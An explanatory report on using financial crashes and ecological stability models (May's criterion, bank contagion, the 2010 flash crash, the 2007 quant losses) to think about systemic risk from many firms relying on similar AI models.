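# Financial crashes as a model for instability caused by AI

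## How ecology was used to explain bank failures

Some economists, regulators and AI researchers use financial crashes as a model for the instability that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause. They note that a financial system can fail all at once even when each firm in it looks safe on its own. They worry that many institutions may come to depend on the same or very similar AI models, data or providers, a condition called AI monoculture, and so make the same mistake at the same time.

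Much of the theory comes from ecology. After the banking crisis that began in 2007, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the Oxford zoologist Robert May took methods that biologists had developed for food webs and epidemics and applied them to banks. They published the result in *Nature* as *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011).

### Basic terms

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails, rather than just one of its members. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025), a review of the mathematical models, treats it as a collective property that arises from the connections between firms and can grow because each firm is trying to reduce its own risk. *Systemic Risk*, by the International Association of Deposit Insurers, adds the condition that the disruption could seriously harm the economy outside finance.

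A cascade is a chain of failures or forced sales in which each causes more. If a bank cannot repay its loans, for example, the banks that lent to it may fail too. A fire sale is forced selling that lowers the price of an asset and so hurts everyone else who holds it, including firms that never did business with the seller.

A tipping point is a threshold past which a small further change abruptly moves a system into a different state. A system has hysteresis if undoing the change that caused a shift does not undo the shift. For instance, a shallow lake that fertiliser has turned murky can stay murky after the fertiliser drops back to its old level. A system can have a tipping point without hysteresis. The models below cannot settle whether real market crashes have either, which is an empirical question.

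### May's stability criterion

In the 1950s and 1960s many ecologists thought that complexity made nature stable. A predator with several kinds of prey can survive the loss of one, so a food web with more links ought to absorb more damage. In 1972 May argued mathematically for the opposite. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes his paper as something of a polemic and his model as a null model, a baseline with no special structure.

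The model begins with many species in balance. Each species would return to its normal numbers after a disturbance if it lived alone. May then linked the species at random, so that each interacts with m others on average and each effect is equally likely to be helpful or harmful. The effects have a typical strength α, measured relative to how strongly a species corrects itself. He asked whether a small disturbance to this web dies away or grows.

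Whether the system is stable depends on the eigenvalues of the table of interactions, the numbers that determine how fast each pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* (Thorne, 2026) explains that the eigenvalues of a large random table lie roughly within a disk whose radius is α√m in May's units. Self-correction can hold down any disturbance as long as this radius is below 1, so the system is stable if mα² (the radius squared) is less than 1 and unstable if it is more.

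Suppose each species has ten links, so m = 10. At α = 0.30, the product mα² is 0.90 and the web is stable. At α = 0.35, it is 1.225 and the web is unstable. Interactions are one sixth stronger and no species has lost its own ability to recover, but the community no longer returns to balance. In a large system, this transition is sharp. Someone who studied the species one at a time would find nothing wrong before or after it, a feature that later interested people who worked on banks.

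The criterion applies to random webs, and real ones are not random. In the lecture slides *Stability and Complexity in Financial Ecosystems*, May (2014) called real webs the winnowed products of evolution and said that ecology's task had become to find the structures that reconcile complexity with stability. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, found one such structure. Links between predator and prey stabilise a web, while competition and mutual benefit destabilise it. In Thorne's version, the radius of the disk is multiplied by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the effects that two species have on each other. That correlation is negative for predator and prey, since one gains what the other loses. If ρ is −0.5, the unstable web in the example has a radius of 0.55 instead of 1.11 and is comfortably stable. A large, complex system can therefore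 be stable if its links are arranged in the right way, which has to be checked separately for banks.

### How one bank's failure reaches others

Haldane and May wrote that claims on other financial firms made up perhaps as much as two thirds of the growth in banks' balance sheets over recent decades, which gave them a practical reason to look at links between banks. They took their model of a bank from earlier work and called it deliberately oversimplified. In the model, a bank owns loans to other banks and "external" assets such as mortgages and bonds, and it owes money to other banks and to depositors. Its net worth, γ, is what it owns minus what it owes, and the bank fails when losses use that up.

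The model sets a bank's total assets at 1. The bank has lent a share θ of these to other banks, so its external assets are 1 − θ. If a shock destroys a fraction f of the external assets, the bank loses f(1 − θ), and it fails if this loss exceeds its net worth, γ. The z banks that lent to it then split the remaining loss, f(1 − θ) − γ, equally. May and Arinaminpathy (2009), who give the full equations in an earlier paper, *Systemic risk*, add that no lender can lose more than it lent. A lender also fails if its part of the loss exceeds its own γ.

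When f = 0.1, θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.02, the shock costs the first bank 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, four times its net worth, and leaves a shortfall of 0.06. If the bank has two creditors, each loses 0.03 and fails, but if it has five, each loses only 0.012 and survives. In the two-creditor case, each creditor has a shortfall of 0.01 to pass on, so its own two creditors lose 0.005 apiece and the cascade stops at three banks. Losses on loans shrink at each step because each bank absorbs part of them and divides the rest among its creditors. More connections therefore make this kind of cascade less likely, although Haldane and May point out that a cascade that does get through a well-connected system takes down more banks.

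A fire sale of a failed bank's assets lowers their price for every bank that holds them, not only the failed bank's creditors, and each further failure lowers it again. May and Arinaminpathy use a simple rule under which prices fall by about 10 per cent when a tenth of the system's assets has been sold. In the worked example, with a system of 25 banks, one failure cuts prices by 3.9 per cent and costs every other bank 0.031. This is more than each bank's net worth of 0.02, so all 24 fail, however many creditors the first bank had. In a system of 100 banks, the same failure costs each of the others only 0.008, which they can bear. But if the first bank has two creditors and they fail as before, three banks are selling, the loss to each survivor rises to 0.024, and the remaining 97 fail too. The rule is crude, since it assumes that all banks hold the same assets, but it shows how a small chain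 of bad loans can start a large fire sale.

The two authors also ran simulations with more varied holdings. Each of 25 banks held five classes of asset, and five banks shared each class. Near the threshold, no other bank failed after the first in most runs, but in the few runs where a second bank failed, the whole system collapsed. That result depended on the assumption that a mild fall in an asset's price becomes severe when a bank holding the asset fails. Without it, very mild price falls made almost no difference.

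Banks can also pass on distress by hoarding cash. A bank that fears for its own funding calls in its loans to other banks or shortens their terms, and those banks then do the same to the banks they lend to. The shock does not weaken as it spreads, because net worth can absorb a loss but cannot supply missing cash. According to Haldane and May, many people thought this was the most important feature of the crisis. The equations above leave out hoarding because they hold all lending fixed during the cascade. May and Arinaminpathy called this omission arguably the most serious deficiency of their study.

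Later work with real balance sheets supports this ranking of the channels. Caccioli reports that simulations of default on interbank loans usually produce little contagion when calibrated to actual banking systems, and that shared assets have a larger effect. The channels also reinforce each other. In a study of Austrian banks that he co-wrote, neither channel produced large cascades alone, but together they could destabilise the system if the banks' holdings were similar enough.

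### Why identical banks can be a danger

The 2011 paper's argument about that similarity is the one most directly relevant to AI. Haldane and May wrote that too much similarity among banks can minimise the risk to each bank while maximising the chance that all of them collapse. They illustrate this with a small calculation, taking its main idea from Nicholas Beale and colleagues.

There are N banks and N assets whose values are uncorrelated. The published formula follows if each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and a bank fails when its holdings are worth less than some small number ε. If each bank holds one asset that no other bank holds, each fails with probability ε, and all fail together with probability ε^N because the assets are independent.

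Now suppose every bank holds an equal share of every asset. A bank's holdings are then worth the average of the N asset values, and it fails if that average is below ε, which means the values add up to less than Nε. With two assets, the pairs of values that cause failure fill a triangle with two sides of length 2ε and an area of (2ε)²/2. With N assets, the region is a corner of an N-dimensional cube, and its volume is (Nε)^N/N!, provided that Nε is not above 1. This volume is the probability that a given bank fails and, because the banks are identical, also the probability that they all fail.

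For five banks and ε = 0.01 the results are as follows.

| | Each bank holds its own asset | All banks hold the same mix |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 1 in 100 | 2.6 in a billion |
| At least one bank fails | 4.9 in 100 | 2.6 in a billion |
| All five fail | 0.1 in a billion | 2.6 in a billion |

Each bank is almost four million times safer, but joint collapse is 26 times more likely. This second ratio is N^N/N!, where N is the number of banks. It does not depend on ε and rises quickly with N, to about 2,760 for ten banks.

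The size of this penalty depends on the assumed distribution of asset values. If each asset either kept its full value or became worthless, a mixed portfolio would fail only if all the assets became worthless, so mixing would carry no penalty. But under any distribution, identical banks are at least as likely to collapse together as specialised ones, because whenever all the assets are below ε, their average is too.

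Taken literally, the calculation does not favour specialised banks either. At least one bank fails about one time in twenty when the banks specialise, and practically never when their holdings are identical. To prefer the specialised system, a regulator would have to consider the collapse of all five banks roughly 20 million times worse than the failure of one. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011) states that the interests of banks and regulator diverge if the regulator gives greater weight to avoiding multiple failures. The practical case for variety depends on two facts that the calculation leaves out. Real assets tend to fall together in a crisis, which makes joint collapse far more likely than the calculated few in a billion, and banks with the same holdings sell them into the same falling market.

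### Policy proposals and the replies in *Nature*

Haldane and May drew several proposals from these models. Regulators had been setting capital requirements so that each bank had about the same small chance of failing, 0.1 per cent for example. Haldane and May proposed basing them instead on the damage that a bank's failure would do to everyone else. The largest and best-connected banks would then hold the largest capital buffers, potentially by a wide margin. The idea comes from epidemiology, where prevention is more effective when it concentrates on "super-spreaders", the few individuals who infect many others. They also proposed that buffers rise in booms and fall in recessions. For derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset, they favoured central clearing houses that stand between the two sides of each trade, as long as the clearing houses are extremely robust.

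Two further proposals concern the structure of the system. Before the crisis, banks had come to rely on the same short-term funding, complex credit products and statistical models of risk, and Haldane and May wanted regulators to encourage diversity in all three. They also proposed modularity, which means dividing a system into compartments so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. Their example was the Volcker rule, then a recent American proposal to separate hedge funds and banks' trading on their own account from ordinary banking. Modularity is in some tension with the arithmetic of loans, in which more creditors meant more safety. It makes more sense as a defence against hoarding and against the rare cascade that reaches the whole system.

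"Systemic risk in banking ecosystems" acknowledged that ecosystems and financial systems differ in major ways. Today's ecosystems have survived long evolution, whereas financial systems are young, so the survival of a financial structure is weaker evidence that it is stable. Governments also interfere with selection among banks, above all by rescuing those that are too big to fail, so evolution in finance has often been "survival of the fattest".

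*Nature* printed two responses in the same issue. In one, *Proposing policy by analogy is risky* (2011), the physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on the models before their results had been rigorously tested against financial data. He compared the models to a paper plane, which is good for explaining flight but useless as a design for an airliner. Tiny changes in the assumptions of such a model, he wrote, can turn a stable outcome into an unstable one. The participants in a market and the connections between them also change within moments, which standard models of food webs and epidemics do not allow for.

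The worked example supports his point about assumptions. With five creditors, the failure stopped at one bank because the creditors recovered most of their money. Some of the models Haldane and May drew on assume that creditors of a failed bank recover nothing. Under that assumption, each of the five creditors loses its whole loan of 0.04, twice its net worth, and fails. Their own creditors then fail in the same way, until almost every bank has failed.

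A different rule for how losses spread can reverse the effect of connections. In *Pathways towards instability in financial networks*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2017) let lenders mark down a loan as soon as the borrower weakens, before it defaults. They used the balance sheets of 50 large European banks and estimated who had lent to whom, because the real figures are confidential. They then added loans at random while keeping each bank's total lending and borrowing fixed. The network could become unstable when only about 3 per cent of all possible loans existed, because the added loans had created closed loops through which a loss could return to the bank where it began. Their criterion for instability resembles May's, except that species can help or harm each other, and these effects partly cancel, whereas a bank's losses only harm its lenders. A large random network of banks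 therefore becomes unstable when the average bank has lent other banks more than its own net worth.

The economist Thomas Lux defended the comparison with ecology in *Network theory is sorely required* (2011). He agreed that nobody should equate banks and hedge funds with predators and prey, but he thought knowledge about structure carries over, because similar connections can produce similar behaviour in very different systems. He argued that economics had neglected this because it modelled a single representative actor. It therefore had little to offer on how failures spread, even though the default of Lehman Brothers in 2008 had brought the entire system close to collapse. He too wanted to go beyond toy models, using data on how derivatives connect banks and research on how banks choose their partners.

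Researchers have since run some of the tests that Johnson asked for. In one that Caccioli describes, they fitted a model of shared assets to the 2007 balance sheets of American commercial banks and checked it against the banks that failed between 2008 and 2011. Failures in the model jumped abruptly as assets became harder to sell or the initial shock grew, and its predictions partly explained which banks failed.

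## The 2010 flash crash, and whether market crashes are tipping points

### Price impact

In the models of shared assets, the outcome depends heavily on how hard an asset is to sell. Economists measure this by price impact, which is how far a given volume of buying or selling moves the price. May and Arinaminpathy's simple rule for fire sales treats price impact as fixed. In real markets it changes from minute to minute, and on 6 May 2010 it rose enough to turn one large sale into a crash.

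An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Someone who wants to sell immediately trades with the highest offer to buy, then the next highest, and so on down the list. The volume of these waiting orders is the market's depth. The less depth there is, the further a sale of a given size moves the price.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Its price moves in steps of 0.25 index points, which in May 2010 was about 0.025 per cent of the price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 500 contracts were usually on offer at the best price. If there are buy orders for 500 contracts at every step, a sudden sale of 5,000 contracts uses up the orders at ten steps and lowers the price by 0.25 per cent. If there are orders for only five contracts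 at each step, the same sale uses up the orders at 1,000 steps and lowers the price by 25 per cent. Real sales usually lower the price less, because new buyers come in as it falls, but they take time to arrive.

Intermediaries buy from people who want to sell now, then resell later. They limit how much they hold because the price may fall before they resell. Kirilenko and colleagues point to a model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang in which standing ready to trade is costly, so intermediaries keep too little capacity for a rare, very large sell order. When one arrives, the price must drop until somebody else wants to buy, so a crash can happen without any bad news about the companies.

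### How the crash unfolded

Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their joint report of 30 September 2010 is the standard account. All times below are New York time.

At 2:32 p.m., on a volatile day when market depth was already shrinking, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. ThinkAdvisor's *Flash Crash Panel Meets to Review CFTC-SEC Report* (2010) names the seller as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company could have sold the contracts as one block or had a person manage the sale. Instead, it used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume,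 regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas the company had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

The rule was weak because trading volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. High-speed traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds, bought some of the first contracts but soon began to pass them among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

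Selling under such a rule can cause more selling. Suppose each contract that the algorithm sells leads to k contracts of trading in total. Its sales in one minute then add 0.09k times as many sales in the next. If k is above about 11, the selling grows without any further cause. The value of k that afternoon is uncertain, but the churning could have sped up the sale even if k was lower.

By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. The E-mini had lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. It acts when waiting orders would carry the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel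 orders but not trade, and an auction then set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices steadied and soon began to rise.

By then the fall had spread to shares. Some buyers of the E-mini were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, which moved the selling into the stock market. Many firms' automated systems had stopped trading in response to the sudden fall, so some shares had few buyers even after the futures had begun to recover. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level, added to the selling.

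Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels, some at a cent or less. But more than 98 per cent of the shares traded then changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop.

### What the high-speed traders did

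Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction during the main trading hours of 6 May and the three days before, using data that identified each of more than 15,000 accounts by a code. They looked for accounts that behaved like intermediaries, buying and selling all day without building up a large position. An intermediary's end-of-day position could average no more than 5 per cent of its trading volume, and its position during the day could differ only slightly from its end-of-day position. They called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. They sorted the accounts by their behaviour on the three earlier days so that the crash could not affect the grouping.

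They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with prices, and tested whether the relationship changed while the price was falling. It changed significantly for the Market Makers but not for the High Frequency Traders. On all four days the High Frequency Traders tended to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell. On the three ordinary days they made 34 per cent of the purchases that took up a waiting offer, but 58 per cent of the last such purchases before a price rise.

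They also kept to the same limits. Their combined holdings did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and those of all the intermediaries together never exceeded 6,000. While the price was falling, long-term investors as a group sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Shortly before the pause, the high-speed traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

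A fixed rule that is harmless on ordinary days can therefore do damage on an unusual one. A holding limit of a few thousand contracts protects the firm and has little effect on the market while buyers and sellers roughly balance. When a sale many times larger arrives, the same limit makes an intermediary sell just when buyers are scarce. The fund's 9 per cent rule had the same weakness, because it worked only if high volume meant plenty of willing buyers. Watching either program on the three previous days would have revealed little about what it would do on 6 May.

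The down phase in the study lasted less than fourteen minutes, and a test that finds no significant change in so short a period does not prove that there was none. Holdings and prices also influence each other, so the relationship between them does not show which caused which. The regulators' account of the E-mini drew partly on an early version of the study, so the study is not fully independent support for that account.

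### Other explanations, and new circuit breakers

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the links between trading venues. They studied the large seller's own trades and argued that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. This fits well with the transaction records, which Kirilenko and colleagues used to show that arbitrageurs and similar traders had absorbed most of the long-term investors' excess selling. If these traders stopped, the E-mini lost its largest group of buyers. But fragmentation can't be the whole explanation, because all E-mini trading takes place on a single exchange. It better explains why there were so few buyers than why the selling began.

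Some have blamed the crash on a single trader, Navinder Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in west London. In 2015 American authorities charged him with spoofing, or placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. He pleaded guilty the following year. According to the authorities, his program kept large sell orders in the E-mini order book for more than two hours on the day of the crash. These orders may have helped to drive buyers away. But he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many days without a crash. Kirilenko and colleagues' data cannot be used to work out how much he contributed, because they include only completed trades, and spoofers intend to cancel their orders before they trade. At most, he seems to have weakened the market before the large sale overwhelmed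 it.

The regulators responded mainly with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large price move. The United States already had one for the whole stock market, but the fall on 6 May did not trigger it. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. A system called limit up-limit down replaced this pause from 2013. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for the whole market to falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. The SEC also banned "stub quotes", placeholder offers far from the market price that had allowed trades at a cent.

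These rules copy the E-mini market's trading pause, which gives buyers time to return and appeared to work. They do not make intermediaries hold more when selling is heavy, and they help only if the traders who return do not all want to sell too.

### August 2007: many funds with one strategy

An episode three years earlier came closer to that danger. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by statistical methods suffered unprecedented losses. They bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold borrowed shares that the models rated as expensive, which is called selling short. The effects of a general rise or fall in the market then largely cancel out, so each fund looks safe by its own measures. Khandani and Lo, in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, quote the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, who spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several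 days in a row". Under the usual bell curve, even one such move should practically never happen, so the risk models were probably wrong.

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large portfolios of this kind had to be closed quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more cash. Closing such a portfolio means selling the shares that similar funds own and buying back the ones they have sold short. Both trades cost every similar fund money, and some of those funds then have to close positions too. This is the fire sale that Haldane and May described, except that the funds held the same assets because they used similar methods.

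In a later paper under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) dated the selling more precisely. Their simulations point to a brief burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market open until 1 p.m. They conclude that intermediaries began withdrawing capital on 8 August, which would have made the remaining sales more damaging. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred the selling from the performance of simulated portfolios and did not see the funds' actual positions.

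The two episodes illustrate different dangers. In 2010, one seller faced a market whose buyers disappeared within minutes, and the crash didn't require other traders to share the seller's strategy. The 2007 episode lasted for days and arose because many funds had independently built nearly the same portfolio. A five-second pause in trading would have done little to help those funds, because they would have had the same reasons to sell when trading resumed.

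### Critical slowing down

People often call crashes like these tipping points, and the term makes a claim that researchers can test. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* *Transitions*, use a simple model of a system that has one:

du/dt = −h + 3u − u³

Here u is the level of the market and h is a pressure that builds slowly. As long as h is between −2 and 2, the market has two stable levels, one high and one low. If h rises past 2, the high level disappears and u falls from 1 to −2. The market then stays low until h drops below −2, so the model also has hysteresis.

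Such a system should give a warning. Near a stable level, a small deviation x fades at a rate α while random shocks of strength σ keep disturbing it:

dx = −αx dt + σ dW

The term dW represents the random shocks. As h approaches 2, the restoring force weakens and α shrinks towards zero, so the system recovers more and more slowly from small shocks, which is called critical slowing down. Critical slowing down measurably raises both the variance of the deviations, σ²/2α, and the correlation between one day's deviation and the next, which is e^(−α) if α is measured per day.

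If α falls from 0.5 to 0.1, for example, the variance becomes five times as large and the correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.90. If α stays at 0.5 and the shocks grow 2.24 times as strong, the variance also becomes five times as large, but the correlation stays at 0.61. A rise in both measures therefore suggests an approaching tipping point, while a rise in variance alone suggests stronger shocks.

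### Tests on market data

Guttal and colleagues applied this test to the American crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, using the Dow Jones index for all four and the S&P 500 and NASDAQ for the last three. They also tested German and British share indices before the 2000 and 2008 crashes. For each crash, they took about four years of daily closing prices up to the market's peak, removed the long-term trend, and calculated the variance and the day-to-day correlation over a moving window of 500 trading days. The correlation showed little or no upward trend before any of the crashes. The variance rose before all of them, but the statistical support was weaker for some indices than for the Dow.

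The study concludes that crashes probably happen when growing random shocks knock the market into its other state while it is still far from a tipping point, not because the market drifts up to that point. The data fit this account, but rising variance with a steady correlation would also appear in a market that has only one stable state and suffers larger and larger shocks. The study does not establish whether the shocks come from outside the market or from traders' own behaviour.

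Rising variance is not a reliable warning sign either. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, Guttal and colleagues found sixteen periods in which variance rose strongly. Seven of them were not near any crisis. They count the other nine as warnings, but one of those ended in May 1927, more than two years before the 1929 crash.

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, ran a similar test with a stricter check for chance. They studied Black Monday in October 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, the end of the dot-com boom in 2000 and the crisis of 2008. For 2008 they used measures of credit risk between banks and expected volatility as well as share prices. Moving windows overlap, so neighbouring values resemble each other and can seem to form a trend where there is none. To allow for this, the researchers built 1,000 artificial price histories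 from randomly drawn daily returns and counted how often a trend as strong as the real one appeared.

Only one result was evidence of slowing down. In the 200 trading days before the 1987 crash, the day-to-day correlation of the S&P 500 rose more than it did in 95.5 per cent of the artificial histories. Over 500 days this trend disappeared. Diks and colleagues tested six series over two lengths, which made twelve tests of the correlation alone. If those tests were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance about 46 per cent of the time, so the 1987 result is weak evidence. The increase in variance was not significant at that threshold before any of the four crises, although Diks and colleagues note that they used shorter windows than Guttal and colleagues.

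The failure to find slowing down is not strong evidence against tipping points either. Diks and colleagues point out that share prices behave much like a random walk, in which each day's price is the previous day's plus an unpredictable change. The correlation between successive prices is therefore close to 1 even in calm times and has little room to rise. They add that traders, unlike lakes, react to forecasts, so a credible warning of a crash could cause one. They also cite a study that reported slowing down in the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, though Guttal and colleagues question whether that result would hold under different settings of the method.

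### A crash that reverses within minutes

Tests on daily prices provide no evidence about an event that lasted 36 minutes. The best evidence about the flash crash is the recovery. With hysteresis, the price would have stayed low even after the selling ended. On 6 May, it began to recover while the fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51 as prices rose. The low price was therefore not a new stable state.

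There may still have been a threshold in the supply of buyers. When a price falls fast enough, buyers withdraw, which makes it fall faster. Such a loop can start and stop abruptly, which would explain why a five-second pause appeared to be enough to stop the fall. That would be a tipping point without hysteresis. But the pause was an intervention, and nobody can know how far or for how long the E-mini would have fallen without it.

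The 2008 crisis is a better candidate for a lasting shift, since markets took years to recover. But a slow recovery does not prove hysteresis, because many of the bad loans and weakened banks that had caused the fall were still there.

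## Why AI models in finance may err together

The hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 had independently built similar portfolios. AI could make such similarity more common in three ways.

Herding means acting alike because each actor follows the others or the same signal. If a hundred funds see a share falling, take the fall as bad news and sell, they are herding. In an AI monoculture, the funds all use the same model, or models that learned from the same data, so a shared flaw can make them all sell even if none of them can see what the others are doing. Funds using different models with no common flaw could still sell together if every model received the same forged news story. This resembles herding on a signal, but the fault is in the information.

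A remedy for one cause of shared errors may do nothing about the others. Hiding each trader's orders from the others would stop funds from copying each other's sales, but it would not remove a flaw in a model they share. Using different models might remove that flaw, but it would not help against a forgery that all the models treat as genuine.

### Gensler and Bailey's argument

Gary Gensler, then a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and his research assistant Lily Bailey raised an early version of the worry in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, passes data through many layers of simple calculations and adjusts a very large number of internal settings until the outputs fit the training examples. Gensler and Bailey considered it a fundamental break with earlier techniques because it predicts so much better. But it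 needs a great deal of data, and it is hard to explain why a model produced a particular output. They argued that broad adoption of deep learning could make the financial system more uniform and more interconnected, and could open gaps in regulation.

Gensler and Bailey described five ways deep learning could make the financial system fragile, which Betsy Vereckey summarises in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*. One is reliance on the same data. A few datasets tend to dominate a field, as Google's do for road traffic, and Gensler and Bailey expected models built on the same data to make "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep". They called this herding, but in this report's terms it is monoculture.

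AI models may also err together because of how they are designed. Gensler and Bailey cited a precedent from before the 2008 crisis, when investors in collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans sold in slices) relied on ratings from the same three agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch. They also thought that the way deep learning models are built makes them more sensitive, which could make rare, extreme events more prominent.

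If many firms offer investment advice through similar chatbots, their clients may all move into or out of the same kind of asset. A more direct link is algorithmic coordination, in which models at different firms communicate and end up following the same strategy. Regulators might not recognise this until afterwards, because the models' behaviour would be hard to explain.

Regulation is the remaining pathway. Gensler and Bailey expected lightly regulated start-ups to adopt deep learning faster than large banks, which face more rules, and small local banks, which have fewer resources. Some financial activity could then move to the firms that regulators watch least. Gensler and Bailey thought rules written for older kinds of data analysis would probably be inadequate, so they considered new policy tools.

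Gensler later repeated the warning as chair of the SEC. In 2023 he told *The New York Times* that reliance on a handful of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, could cause another financial crisis. He also spoke to Bloomberg of "the crisis of 2032 or 2028". The AI rules he proposed that summer addressed conflicts of interest when financial firms use predictive software on their customers, rather than reliance on the same few models.

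### Official warnings in late 2026

On 16 November 2026, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave a speech in Milan on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. His argument about data was similar to Gensler and Bailey's. According to *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026), he said that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways. A flaw common to those models, or manipulated inputs, could then disrupt markets more widely. But he added that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously.

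The Federal Reserve had also asked its contacts about risks to the financial system, and 87 per cent named AI, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The contacts pointed to cyberattacks, the complex financing of the AI industry, and a stock market fall if AI earnings slow, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about monoculture.

Two days after the speech, the European Central Bank (ECB) published Christian Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026). It mainly adds that firms can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, as EconoTimes explained in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, if one bank uses a provider's model to score loans and another uses it to detect fraud, an outage at the provider would interrupt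 both. On 26 November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee made a similar point in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), writing that growing AI capabilities were deepening connections across the system through common technologies and providers.

In a survey of British firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80 per cent of full respondents used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The committee judged that firms still made limited use of agents in the most important financial functions.

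Those percentages do not show how many firms depend on the same model, which is needed to measure monoculture. The ECB study called for better data on AI use. Without such data, the best evidence comes from experiments on the models themselves.

### The risk floor

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when many models make similar mistakes. Andrew Lo co-wrote both this paper and the studies of the August 2007 losses.

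In this model of the market, the price moves by the average of all the traders' actions. Each action has two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between an asset's true value and its price, and it pushes the price towards that value. The remainder is the part that the gap does not explain. Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, and an AI model usually buys half a share for each dollar of gap. Its corrective trade is then 10 shares. If it actually buys 13, the remainder is 3 shares.

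This remainder counts as the model's error here, although it can include sensible reactions to other information. Suppose there are N models whose errors each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the total error is the sum of N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

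Var(average error) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, because independent errors cancel out. The second term, the risk floor, is the part of a group's combined error that stays the same however many members are added.

From the trading decisions of seven LLMs, Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48. The formula then gives these variances for the average error:

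| Number of models | Correlated (ρ ≈ 0.48) | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

The combined error of a hundred of these models has about 48 times the variance it would have if the models were independent. The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so combining a hundred independent models would make the typical error 90 per cent smaller than a single model's, while combining a hundred of the correlated ones makes it only about 31 per cent smaller. Their errors cancel no better than those of about two independent models, however many of them trade.

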